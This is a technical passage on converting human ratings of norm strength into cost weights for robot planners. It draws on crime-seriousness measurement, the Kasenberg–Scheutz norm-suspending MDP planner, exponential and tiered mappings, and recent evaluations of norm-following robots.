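A robot often has to weigh a prescription against a prohibition, but a rating of 7 for one may not equal a 7 for the other. One group of Malle's raters answered a question about wanting, for prescriptions, and another group answered a question about deterring, for prohibitions. A community can want something badly without doing much about it, but deterring people takes some effort.

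Ratings from separate groups would be hard to compare even if the questions matched. People judge size relative to other things of the same kind, so they can call a dog big and a house small even though the house is larger. They judge wrongdoing the same way. In nine experiments, *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) found that a humiliating prank could be rated as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse, when different people rated the two acts on ordinary labelled scales. This result disappeared when participants judged each act against an explicit benchmark. Malle's raters saw all the words on their own side together, which protects the order within each side, but they had no benchmark connecting the sides.

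There is also some reason to doubt that one point is worth the same on both scales. *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) reports four experiments in which 1,617 people were asked about pairs of people who had done similar acts of different magnitude. The same difference in magnitude had a greater effect on how morally responsible people seemed when the acts were good than when they were bad. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments contrasted good acts with bad ones, while a robot compares two bad things, a neglected duty and a forbidden act.

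If differences between ratings were meaningful on both scales, two matches between the scales would be enough to convert one into the other. For example, people might judge that leaving out a "required" act is as bad as doing a "barred" one, and that leaving out an "encouraged" act is as bad as doing an "objectionable" one. The 3.99 points between the two prescription words would then equal the 3.58 points between the two prohibition words, so each prescription point would equal about 0.9 prohibition points. "Expected", with a mean of 8.87, would correspond to about 8.2 on the prohibition scale, between "unacceptable" and "barred". Nobody has collected these matches for Malle's words, so the conversion rate between the two scales is still unknown.

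### How criminologists put numbers on crimes

Criminologists faced the same problem long before roboticists did. Gottfredson's *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (1981) opens with a question from the sociologist Robert Merton: "Is one homicide to be equated with ten petty thefts?" The FBI's crime index counted every offence equally, so a hundred extra petty thefts raised it as much as a hundred extra murders.

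In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, tried to work out how far apart offences are in seriousness from simple choices between them. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences and had them underline the worse one in each pair. He assumed that the more people disagree about which of two offences is worse, the closer the two are in seriousness. If 90% of people think offence A is worse than offence B, but only 55% think B is worse than C, then A is much further from B than B is from C.

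To turn these percentages into distances, Thurstone assumed that the perceived seriousness of each crime varies around a typical value, following a normal curve. The distance between two crimes k and a is then

S_k − S_a = z × σ

where z is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the percentage, and σ is the spread of the perceived differences. For 90%, z is 1.28, and for 55% it is 0.13, so the first distance is about ten times the second. He treated σ as the same for every pair and used it as his unit of measurement.

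The method predicted the students' choices well. For example, the finished scale implied that 83% of them would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. But 56% of the students thought homicide worse than rape when they compared the two directly, while the scale, which also drew on comparisons with the other 17 offences, put rape at the top. Thurstone thought this discrepancy might be only chance variation.

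His scale has no natural zero either. He set vagrancy to 0 because the students found it the least serious, not because they thought it harmless. His distances also depend on the assumption about σ. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1958) thought this assumption was often wrong for quantities such as loudness or heaviness. People may confuse two heavy weights that differ by 50 grams but never confuse two light weights with the same difference. If so, pairs of weights that people confuse equally often differ by the same ratio, not by the same number of grams.

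Stevens preferred *magnitude estimation*, in which people give numbers in proportion to what they perceive. In 1964, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency*. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics later published a much larger survey of the same kind, with 60,000 people. Interviewers told them that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10, and that a crime twice as serious should get 20. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes. The researchers rescaled the scores relative to the theft of one dollar. The results ranged from 0.2 for a child playing truant to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people.

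The survey report treats these scores as ratios, taking a crime scored 20 to be twice as serious in the public's view as one scored 10. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975), in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries*, doubted this. They re-examined earlier surveys in which the theft of a dollar scored 1 in each place, while an assault causing death scored 8 in Taiwan, 26 in the United States and 117 in the Belgian Congo. The differences might reflect how people value life and property. But people also differ in how wide a range of numbers they like to use, and Sellin and Wolfgang had themselves called an individual's choice of range arbitrary. Stevens (1966), in *A metric for the social consensus*, suggested that this variation might be noise that averages out. Pease and colleagues knew of no evidence that it does so across countries.

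If raters' habits in using numbers don't cancel out, magnitude estimation gives the right ratios only up to an unknown power. Weights of 2 and 9 could then just as well be their square roots, 1.4 and 3. In the kitchen, the robot would then interrupt the phone call at a risk of 47% instead of 22%.

### Whether two violations are twice as bad

Even if the ratios between ratings were perfect, that wouldn't justify adding the ratings. People could consistently judge one theft half as serious as one assault and still think that two thefts together are less serious than the assault. Sellin and Wolfgang needed to add scores to build an index of the total harm from crime. In 1966, a critic named Rose found it "extremely surprising" that they had assumed scores could be added without testing this, and Wolfgang later conceded that adding them remained the most controversial part of the method.

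Pease and colleagues tested whether seriousness scores can be added by asking people whether committing the same offence twice in a short time was twice as serious as committing it once. Only 32% thought so. They concluded that nobody should predict the seriousness of a complex crime from the scores of its parts, though people might still judge complex crimes consistently when asked about them directly.

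The Bureau of Justice Statistics survey provides similar evidence because it describes the same kind of robbery with different losses and injuries. If seriousness were the sum of a score for the loss and a score for the injury, stealing $1,000 instead of $10 would add the same amount whatever the injury. The scores for robberies in which the offender used force are as follows.

| Harm to the victim | $10 stolen | $1,000 stolen | Difference |
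|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Treatment by a doctor | 6.7 | 16.6 | 9.9 |
| Hospital | 14.6 | 16.8 | 2.2 |

Some of this unevenness may come from the design. The survey used 12 versions of the questionnaire, so different people rated different robberies, and the report gives this as a possible reason for a few odd scores. For instance, a bomb that slightly injures one person scored 33.0, while a bomb that slightly injures 20 people scored 30.5. About 5,000 people answered each version, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 9.9 and 2.2.

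Adding ratings causes a more serious problem when quantities are large. In the survey, stealing $10 from outside a building scored 1.7 and stealing $1,000 scored 6.9. A hundred $10 thefts would add up to 170, about 25 times the score for stealing the same sum at once and more than twice the score for a bomb that kills 20 people. That bomb scored only 1.6 times as much as a bomb that kills one person, which scored 43.9.

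A defender of adding could reply that people are bad at judging large numbers, and that nobody wants a robot to treat 20 deaths as less than twice as bad as one. That is a good reason to add up deaths, but designers who do so are relying on a moral principle about how harms combine, so they can't claim that the total reflects what the raters think. The principle is less obvious for minor courtesies. A robot that interrupts a patient twice in one sentence may hardly be ruder than one that interrupts once, and a robot that interrupts a patient every day for a month may be much worse than 30 robots that each do it once.

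The right rule may also depend on the kind of norm. Rottman and Young (2019) found that moral judgments of harmful acts were highly sensitive to how often the acts happened and how large they were, while judgments of impure acts were much less so. If some hospital norms protect things people regard as sacred, one violation may already seem almost as bad as ten. Gottfredson raised the more basic worry that the major studies of crime had all placed offences on one dimension of seriousness without systematically testing whether one was enough. If people judge injury and disrespect separately, they may have no consistent way to weigh one against the other, which a single weight for each norm requires.

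### What research on probability words found

People who agree on a phrase can convert it into very different numbers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

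Psychologists have since found that each person tends to order probability phrases consistently over time, but that the order differs between people. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event. If deontic words work the same way, a single number for "unacceptable" will be wrong for many speakers and many acts.

One remedy is to define the words in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Many readers still took the phrase to mean a lower probability, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside it. A hospital could print an agreed example beside each deontic word on its forms, such as "barred, like discussing a patient's diagnosis in the lift". Staff would then use the words more uniformly, though the examples would still need weights.

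### Better ways to ask

There are several alternatives to averaging ratings, and all of them work better if people compare *violations*, such as "the robot doesn't announce itself" and "the robot discusses a diagnosis in front of a visitor". Failures to act and forbidden acts then belong to one list, which solves the problem of the two sides.

| Method | Question for the raters | What it can give a planner | Main cost |
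|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with an ordinal model | How strong is this norm, from 1 to 11? | Differences, under assumptions about spread | No zero, and little information near the top |
| Paired comparison | Which of these two violations is worse? | A reliable order for both kinds of norm | Many pairs, and distances that depend on disagreement |
| Magnitude estimation | How many times as bad is this as the benchmark? | Ratios, if people use numbers as intended | Sensitivity to the benchmark and to habits with numbers |
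| Direct trade-offs | What risk of this violation is as bad as that one for certain? | Ratios that already include probability | Difficult questions, and some refusals |

Researchers now often analyse *paired comparisons* with the Bradley-Terry model instead of Thurstone's normal curves. It gives each item a positive weight w, and the probability that people judge violation i worse than violation j is

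w_i / (w_i + w_j)

People find these questions easy and don't have to invent a number. But the weights are less like planning costs than they look. In Thurstone's data, 75.4% of the students judged forgery worse than bootlegging, so if that were the only comparison, the model would give forgery about three times the weight. That ratio reflects how many students chose forgery, not how much worse they thought it was. Almost everyone would agree that stealing $11 is worse than stealing $10, so the model would give the $11 theft an enormously larger weight, even though the two thefts are nearly identical.

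In practice, raters often agree almost unanimously about a pair. When Trynes (1993) had 78 people in New Zealand compare ten crimes, they were close to unanimous on so many of the 45 pairs that the analysis needed a special method for incomplete data. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Five norms make ten pairs, but 100 make 4,950, so designers would have to show each rater only a sample.

The model can be fitted to any kind of comparison, so its results are easy to misread. Ramchand, MacDonald and colleagues (2009) used it to estimate the severity of crimes from the order in which young offenders had committed them. Their results were plausible, but an offence could also come late in a criminal career because it takes skill or opportunity. Designers who compared norms by, say, how often staff report violations would likewise be unsure what the weights measure.

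*Magnitude estimation* is better suited to a planner because raters give ratios, and the explicit benchmark prevents results like the prank and the war crime. The choice of benchmark still matters. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments, with 6,075 American adults, in which people readily condemned a worse act more strongly when they started from a milder one. When they started from the worse act, they often condemned the milder one just as strongly, perhaps because they didn't want to seem to excuse it. A mild benchmark, like the bicycle theft, would therefore spread the weights out more than a severe one. Designers could use one of each and compare the ratios.

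With *direct trade-offs*, designers ask people to make the same comparison that the planner will make. Health economists use a similar method, the standard gamble, to measure how bad different illnesses are. On the ward, designers could ask whether it is worse for the robot to be certain to fail to announce itself or to have a 50% chance of handing over medication without checking the wristband. They would then lower the chance until the two seemed equally bad. If that happened at 10%, announcing would get a tenth of the weight of the wristband check. If the invented ratings for these norms, 8.6 and 10.7, were used as weights, the two would be equally bad at 80%, which few nurses would accept.

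This method has a true zero, because the alternative to a violation is no violation. Designers can also check the answers for consistency. If raters judge violation B to be half as bad as A, and C a fifth as bad as B, they should judge C to be a tenth as bad as A when they compare the two directly. Large discrepancies would show that the raters don't have stable ratios in mind.

The questions are hard to answer, though, and people handle very small probabilities poorly. Some will refuse any trade-off, saying that no number of interruptions could justify injuring a patient. They may be protesting against the question, or they may want the rule to hold absolutely, which no finite weight can express.

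Combining methods would probably give designers sound weights with the least effort. They could use trade-offs to set the weights of a few anchor norms, then use the ratings to place the other norms between them, which requires only that people put norms in the right order. Suppose trade-offs gave the wristband check a weight of 100 and announcing a weight of 10. Answering the patient's questions, whose rating of 8.9 falls between the ratings of those two norms, would then get a weight between 10 and 100. If that range were too wide to settle a choice the robot faced, the designers could ask people about one more trade-off.

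## Converting ratings into planning costs

A robot can't use ratings to plan until some rule converts them into costs. In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planner that takes a weight for each norm, and in 2020, Malle and colleagues sketched how a robot could plan with rated norms. Nobody seems to have run the planner on people's ratings. If we do this by hand for one of the planner's published scenarios, the robot damages itself when a warning would have been enough.

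### Planning with rated norms

In an ordinary MDP, an action has value only because of the state it leads to. Malle and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what norms do. A patient is equally well informed whether a robot speaks politely or bluntly, but people prefer the polite version. Designers could include the patient's feelings in the state, but the robot would then have to model people's minds. Norms also help when a robot can't predict the outcome of its action, since it can rely on the community's judgment that complying usually turns out acceptably. Malle and colleagues would therefore attach value to the actions themselves, through the force each one has in a given context.

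They picture the robot's norms as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic force. The table below shows what a small piece of it could look like. All the forces in the table are invented except the 0.3 for efficiency.

| Context | Be quiet | Announce yourself | Answer the patient | Be efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.2 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Patient's room | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.3 |
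| Patient's room, delivering medication | 0.3 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 |
| Patient's room, patient has asked a question | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each row could be a separate MDP, and the robot would switch MDPs as it moved from the hallway to the bedside. The last column covers the robot's own goals, so the community also decides how much speed matters compared with, say, answering a question.

A plan would lose points for violations and gain none for compliance, so its best possible score is zero. A robot with only prohibitions could reach that score by standing still. Prescriptions, including the one to be efficient, give the robot a reason to move.

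Malle and colleagues give no formula for the cost. Suppose the cost of each violation is the size of the norm's force. When the robot delivers medication, announcing itself violates the norms of quiet and efficiency, for a total cost of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Entering silently has a cost of 0.8, so the robot announces itself. But if the announcement takes long enough to count as two violations of the efficiency norm, its cost rises to 0.9 and the robot enters silently.

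Repeated violations of a weak norm can outweigh a violation of any other norm, because no force can exceed 1. Four delays with a force of 0.3 each add up to 1.2, which is more than the force of the strongest possible prohibition. Yet 0.3 is meant to represent a weak norm. If we rescale Malle's ratings from a range of 1 to 11 to a range of 0 to 1, even "frowned upon" is slightly higher, at 0.33, and "suggested" is 0.44.

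The proposal also includes a hard threshold as a safeguard, "such as D_f < 0.5", below which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading norms off. On a scale from −1 to +1, values below 0.5 include every prohibition and the milder prescriptions. The robot would have to ask before breaking a rule against humming, but could neglect its strictest duties without asking. If the threshold refers to strength regardless of sign, the robot would ask only about minor norms. Designers probably want it to ask when a trade-off involves a norm *stronger* than 0.5.

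All of this is a sketch, as Malle and colleagues say. They did not test the planning method in simulation or on a robot.

### A planner that can suspend its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz built and ran a planner based on an existing method that finds the policy most likely to satisfy a set of requirements. When norms conflict, however, every policy has zero chance of satisfying them all, so the method can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. They solved this by letting the robot break norms and incur a penalty.

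1. The designers write each norm as a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, G means "at all future times", so the norm to keep the rooms clean is G roomsClean.
2. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what is true at each time step and tracks whether the norm can still be satisfied.
3. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as vacuuming, and also chooses whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the step, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
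4. The planner combines the robot's world and all the automata into one larger MDP.
5. It then computes the policy with the lowest expected violation cost, using value iteration, a method that repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's cost until the estimates settle.

The violation cost of a course of events is

Viol = Σ γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later violations count less. Kasenberg and Scheutz set γ to 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. A robot that suspends a norm of weight w for ever pays w / (1 − 0.99), or 100 times the weight.

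After each step, the planner also recalculates which past steps to count as suspensions to keep the cost as low as possible. This lets the robot respond sensibly to bad luck. The robot can still have other goals, but the norms take priority over them.

The planner's main practical weakness is that the number of combinations it must consider doubles with each added norm. With four norms, there are 16 combinations of keeping and suspending for every ordinary action, and with 20 norms there are more than a million. The hospital robot's norm base would be far too large unless the planner could identify in advance the few norms that matter in a given situation. Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice.

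### The hand-set weights and what they cost

The simulated robot cleans two rooms while a human wanders between them and makes messes. It has up to four norms, with weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose by hand:

- keep all rooms clean (1)
- don't talk to humans while they are speaking (5)
- don't get damaged (200)
- don't injure humans or allow them to be injured (40,000).

In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't satisfy that norm completely, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, which has a lower planning cost than letting the battery die and suspending the norm forever. The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms.

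| Situation | Plan | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that dries up in three steps | Wait | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 |
| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the human | Leave it for a single step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass, with the human on the phone | Warn the human, then leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
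| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |

In the second situation, 0.125 is the chance that the human walks into the room with the glass in a given step. In the third, the robot needs one step to reach the human, and there is a 0.8 probability that the human will still be on the phone by then. For the cost of vacuuming the glass, the paper refers back to the puddle scenario, but the calculation appears in the scenario after that. The robot waits for the puddle to dry, sacrifices itself when it can't warn anyone, and interrupts the phone call when it can warn the human.

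These choices seem sensible, but Kasenberg and Scheutz give no source for the weights and did not ask anyone whether they agreed with the robot. The last choice also depends on the discount factor. Of the total cost of 103.96, interrupting the call accounts for 3.96 and leaving the glass on the floor forever accounts for 100. If γ were 0.995, the cost of leaving the glass would rise to 200 and the total to 203.98, so the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself. Halving the time step while keeping the same discount rate per minute would require a γ of about that size, so the length of a time step can change what the robot does.

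Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future violations should count less. They considered averaging the cost over all time steps instead, but then no temporary violation would matter, however serious.

### Replacing the weights with ratings

Suppose the designers had used Malle's words instead of choosing weights by hand. They might say that cleaning is "suggested" (5.36), interrupting a phone call is "frowned upon" (4.25) and getting damaged is "forbidden" (10.58). If they ignore the fact that different people rated prescriptions and prohibitions, and use the mean ratings as weights, the costs in the phone-call scenario become:

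| Plan | With the hand-set weights | With the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the human, then leave the glass | 5 × 0.792 + 1 × 100 = 103.96 | 4.25 × 0.792 + 5.36 × 100 ≈ 539 |
| Vacuum the glass and get damaged | 200 | 10.58 |

The robot now vacuums the glass, which is rated "forbidden", to avoid leaving a "suggested" action undone, even though a short warning would have kept the human safe.

The main cause is the narrow range of the ratings. The mean rating for "forbidden" is only 2.5 times that for "frowned upon", the lowest-rated of the ten words, while the largest hand-set weight is 40,000 times the smallest. In this scenario, damage has to weigh a little over 100 times as much as cleaning for the robot to prefer the warning. It weighs 200 times as much with the hand-set weights, but only twice as much with the ratings. If injuring the human is also "forbidden", leaving one room dirty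 forever (536) counts as worse than injuring the human 50 times in a row.

The planner's way of counting makes this worse. People who rate a cleaning norm presumably think about whether a robot does its cleaning or neglects it, but the planner adds the full rating for every time step. If it counted the permanent mess as one violation, warning would cost 5.36 + 3.37 = 8.73, less than the 10.58 for damage, and the robot would make the original choice. But then a one-second mess would cost as much as a permanent one. Designers who want to use ratings for a continuing duty therefore have to ask people about a specific amount of neglect, such as leaving glass on the floor for an hour.

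Another problem is that designers might use "forbidden", the strongest word available, both for damage to the robot and for injury to the human. Any formula that starts from the word alone would then give both norms the same weight. Suppose that, in the scenario without a warning, someone else will clear the glass away after one step. Leaving it costs 5.36 + 10.58 × 0.125 = 6.68, and vacuuming it costs 10.58, so the robot leaves the glass and avoids damage to itself, despite a one-in-eight chance that the human is hurt. With the hand-set weights, vacuuming would cost 200 and leaving the glass 5,001, so the robot would protect the human by vacuuming.

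### Stretching the ratings

A *linear* mapping multiplies every rating by one number and adds another. The multiplication doesn't change which plan the robot chooses, because it affects all plans equally. The addition could, since the ratings have no true zero, but it can't solve the problem here. If the designers subtract 4.25 from every rating, so that interrupting costs nothing, warning still costs 111 and damage only 6.33. They would have to subtract about 5.3 before the robot warned the human. "Frowned upon" would then have a negative weight, and the robot would gain from every call it interrupted.

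In an *exponential* mapping, each additional rating point multiplies the weight by the same factor k:

weight = k^rating

The robot prefers to warn the human if

100 × k^5.36 + 0.792 × k^4.25 < k^10.58

which holds when k is greater than about 2.42. With k = 2 the warning still loses, at 4,122 to 1,531, and with k = 2.5 it wins, at 13,621 to 16,226.

The required size of this factor depends heavily on the designers' choice of words. If they call damage "barred" instead of "forbidden", k has to be about 3.1, and if they call it "unacceptable", about 10.6. Choosing k to get the right answer in one scenario is therefore much like choosing the weights by hand.

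Stevens held that equally confusable stimuli often differ by the same ratio, which gives some reason to expect a mapping of roughly this shape. If rating points behave similarly, each one-point step, whether from 5 to 6 or from 9 to 10, would multiply the seriousness of a violation by the same factor. But nobody has checked this for norm strength.

Exponential mappings also magnify errors. The mean rating for "forbidden" rose by about a point and a half between Malle's third and fourth studies, and with k = 2.5 that rise alone would make the norm four times as heavy. A rating inferred from a single speaker's word is uncertain by about four points either way, so the weight could be off by a factor of 39 in either direction.

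A norm's weight also depends on whether designers average the ratings before or after converting them. Suppose one person rates a norm 5 and another rates it 9. If the designers average first, the rating is 7 and the weight is 610. If they convert each rating first, the weights are 98 and 3,815, which average 1,956. The second method gives much more influence to the stricter person. Designers who say only that they "used exponential weights" leave out this choice, which roughly triples the norm's weight in this example.

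### Putting the norms in strict order

Designers could also sort norms into *priority tiers*, so that the robot breaks a higher-tier norm only if it has no other choice, no matter how many lower-tier norms it must break to avoid doing so. In the phone-call scenario, preventing the forbidden damage would take priority over avoiding the frowned-upon interruption and doing the suggested cleaning, so the robot would warn the human. This method is attractive because it needs only the order of the ratings, which is what Malle's studies support best.

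Tiers are already common in research on self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a "rulebook", a set of driving rules with priorities between them. For example, a car may cross a double white line to avoid a collision because the rule against collisions ranks higher. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which would suit Malle's scale because nobody knows how "called for" compares with "unacceptable".

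Planners generally work with sums, so engineers have looked for weights that reproduce a strict order of rules. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, proved that such weights exist if each rule counts once and the reward for obeying it grows by a factor of more than 2 per level. With three rules and a factor of 2.01, the rewards are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The two lower rewards add up to 6.05. Their planner also uses a small bonus for how well a car obeys all the rules, to separate tied plans. This bonus can make a difference of at most 2.01, which brings the lower rules to 8.06, still below the top rule's 8.12. In simulated traffic, the planner produced between seven and ten plans a second.

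A strict order is thus a kind of exponential mapping, with the norm's level in place of its rating. But the factor of 2 is too small to preserve the order when violations can repeat. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, a norm can cost up to 100 times its weight, so each level would have to weigh 101 times as much as the one below. The weights for four norms would be 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301.

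The hand-set weights fall somewhere in between. A certain, immediate injury has a planning cost of 40,000, compared with 20,600 for breaking the other three norms forever, so the injury norm has nearly strict priority over them. Damage has a cost of 200, which can be outweighed by a permanent mess and endless interruptions, with a combined cost of 600. Kasenberg and Scheutz described a mixture of the two methods, in which a robot follows the highest-ranked norms first and uses weights only among norms of equal rank. They implemented only the weights and left strict orderings to future work.

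Strict tiers cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. With the hand-set weights, the robot accepts damage to itself to prevent an injury only if the risk of injury exceeds 0.5% (200 / 40,000). With strict tiers, it would accept damage to remove a risk of one in a billion. Almost anything a robot does near people changes their risk of injury slightly, so the norms in the lower tiers would hardly ever affect its choices. A designer could tell the robot to ignore risks below some threshold, but would then need a reason for choosing that threshold. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a method for optimising under ranked rules that approaches strict priority more gradually. A single setting controls how quickly the weights fall from one rule to the next, and raising it makes the lower rules count for less.

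Tiers also make small differences in ratings matter too much. If the boundary between two tiers were at 7.3, the robot would break a norm rated 7.2 any number of times, even a thousand, to avoid breaking one rated 7.4 once.

### How well tiers and weights match people's choices

The best evidence on how people trade off rules comes from driving. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same situation in two ways, and asked them to choose the more reasonable drive. The resulting dataset contains their choices for 1,682 pairs. The researchers then compared a rulebook, which experts had written without seeing these choices, with several statistical models trained on them. One model, a logistic regression, gives each of 14 rules a weight and adds up the weighted violations, much as a norm planner does.

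The rulebook gave no ranking for 118 of the pairs, mostly because the car had come too close to vehicles on the left in one video and on the right in the other. For the remaining pairs, its rankings matched the crowd's choices 78.9% of the time. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) later grouped the driving rules into tiers such as safety, staying on the road and being predictable to others. These tiers matched 80.9% of the crowd's choices, compared with 79.1% for logistic regression. The margins of error are around two points, so neither method is clearly better. Neither could do much better, since a typical person agreed with the crowd's overall verdict only about 84% of the time.

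Chang and colleagues then let the order of the tiers vary between situations, which raised the match to about 85% or 86%. They seem to have chosen the orders using the same judgments they were trying to match, so some of this gain probably wouldn't carry over to new situations. One change is still informative. When pedestrians walked close to the car, the original tiers favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to keep its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. People were considering who was responsible for the violation as well as which rule was stronger, and a fixed norm weight doesn't account for responsibility.

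These results don't transfer directly to robots with rated norms. Nobody had rated the driving rules for strength. People also watched finished drives, so they never had to weigh a small risk of something terrible against a guaranteed inconvenience. The tiers and the weights might have differed more if they had.

### What evidence would justify a mapping

A mapping needs to do more than reproduce the robot's original choice in the phone-call scenario, because the designers made that choice. Some people might well prefer the robot to pick up the glass and get damaged. Designers need to know what people would choose. They could distinguish the three mappings with one question, by asking people how many "suggested" things a robot would have to leave undone before that was as bad as doing one "forbidden" thing.

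| Mapping | Answer it implies |
|---|---|
| Linear, with the ratings as weights | About 2 |
| Exponential, with k = 2.5 | About 120 |
| Strict tiers | No number is enough |

The linear answer is hard to believe, but it could be right for some pairs of norms, and people may answer differently for different acts. Designers would therefore need to ask people about real violations, stating how long each one lasts, and not just about the words.

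The answers would support an exponential mapping only if they gave roughly the same factor per rating point at both ends of the scale. They would support tiers only if people refused to accept a stronger violation to avoid weaker ones, however many weaker ones there were and even when the stronger violation was very unlikely. A person who says that no amount of untidiness justifies an injury may still let a robot tidy a room when it has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone. That person gives injuries a very high but finite weight rather than placing them in a strict tier.

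Designers would then have to test the mapping on new choices. They could follow Helou and colleagues and show people pairs of plans for the same situation, fit k or the tier boundaries to the choices in half of the situations, and see how well the result predicts choices in the other half. The pairs should include many conflicts between one strong norm and several weak ones, since the mappings agree about most other conflicts. Even if a simple mapping did no better than weights fitted directly to the choices, the ratings would still be useful for norms that nobody had time to compare.

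### Systems from 2025 and 2026

No robot system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to set its norm weights from ratings of deontic words. Planners with weighted norms are common in robot navigation. *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes that designers have long added penalties for things like walking through a group of people. They either set the weights by hand or infer them from demonstrations. Other planners use assumed costs. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), simulated agents multiply the cost of breaking each norm by the probability that the norm exists. This keeps uncertainty about whether a norm exists separate from the norm's strength, but the costs don't come from people. The agents use costs mainly for prohibitions. When an obligation comes up, they switch to a separate planning mode to try to fulfil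 it.

The closest recent work uses ratings without converting them into norm weights. *StARS* recommends actions from ratings of appropriateness and models individual users. Abrams and colleagues state priorities as plain rules, such as one telling a robot to deal with hazards before dirty items when tidying a room. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a program called SocialBot resolves conflicts through logic, so a user can add an exception to an earlier norm in simple English. It answered all 1,536 test questions correctly, which shows that the logic works, but someone still has to specify which norm is the exception.

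Other recent studies test planners that have no explicit weights. *RobotValues* (2026) shows household scenes to planners built on vision-language models and records which human values they favour when values conflict. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether planners follow unstated norms, such as washing a dish after using it. In 779 of 1,650 trials without a hint, the planners reached their goal but broke the norm. When told the specific norm, they complied 63.8% of the time, and a larger share of the remaining failures came from trading the norm off against the goal. Telling these planners the norm evidently isn't enough, and a way to set its importance might help with the remaining failures.

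Scheutz has since tried a method without weights, in which no obligation is stronger than any other. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little explain that the earlier weighted methods were feasible only in small domains. Their new program watches agents that follow the norms and infers very cautiously what the norms allow. If every agent takes the same action in a state, the program treats that action as obligatory. If agents take different actions, it treats all of them as permitted. It treats anything it hasn't seen an agent do as forbidden.

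The program was tested in a simulated supermarket, where a shopper has to find the baskets. In 278 of the 349 positions where the shopper had to choose an action, the program found an obligatory one, so it had little left to learn. It completed the task almost every time from the start, whereas an ordinary learning program needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. The new method also avoids norm violations even during learning, whereas shoppers that learned the whole shopping task by trial and error could commit more than 50 in a single early attempt.

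That guarantee holds only if the demonstrators behave perfectly and every action has a predictable result. If chance puts the robot in a position it has never encountered, the program classifies that position as forbidden and provides no way to leave it. Many of the "obligations" are also just efficient routes. A shopper who turns left at the cheese because it is quicker is not obeying a norm, but Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their program can't distinguish efficient choices from obligatory ones.

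The experiment still used weights. To produce demonstrations for the basket task, Scheutz and Little trained a shopper with a penalty of 50 for every violation. The penalty was the same for all 12 kinds of violation the simulation detects, including shoplifting, stealing another shopper's cart and bumping into a wall. Equal penalties do no harm as long as a shopper can obey every norm at once. But if a shopper could avoid knocking someone over only by bumping into two shelves, it would incur a lower total penalty by knocking the person over.

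## Correcting the weights from instructions, feedback and choices

Whichever mapping the designers choose, some of the robot's first weights will be wrong. Malle and colleagues therefore propose a Norm Learning Game, in which people from the community correct the robot before it starts work. The robot gets a task, such as taking Ms Jones her medication, and proposes a plan. People tell it what is wrong with the plan, and the robot changes its norms.

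The first version of the game would use only text, and later versions would use virtual reality, so a bad plan couldn't hurt anyone. Once several people have played, the robot could look for contradictions in their feedback and ask about them. Malle and colleagues propose the game but report no trials of it.

### Three mistakes and how to correct them

Malle and colleagues expect the robot to make at least three kinds of mistake.

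| Mistake | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | The robot plans as if the patient were alone, but a visitor is there | The teacher names the context and may point out how to recognise it |
| Missing norm | The robot collects pain medication without asking the chief physician | The teacher adds the norm |
| Wrong force | The robot walks in through an open door when it should announce itself | The teacher says that announcing matters more, or describes its strength with a deontic word |

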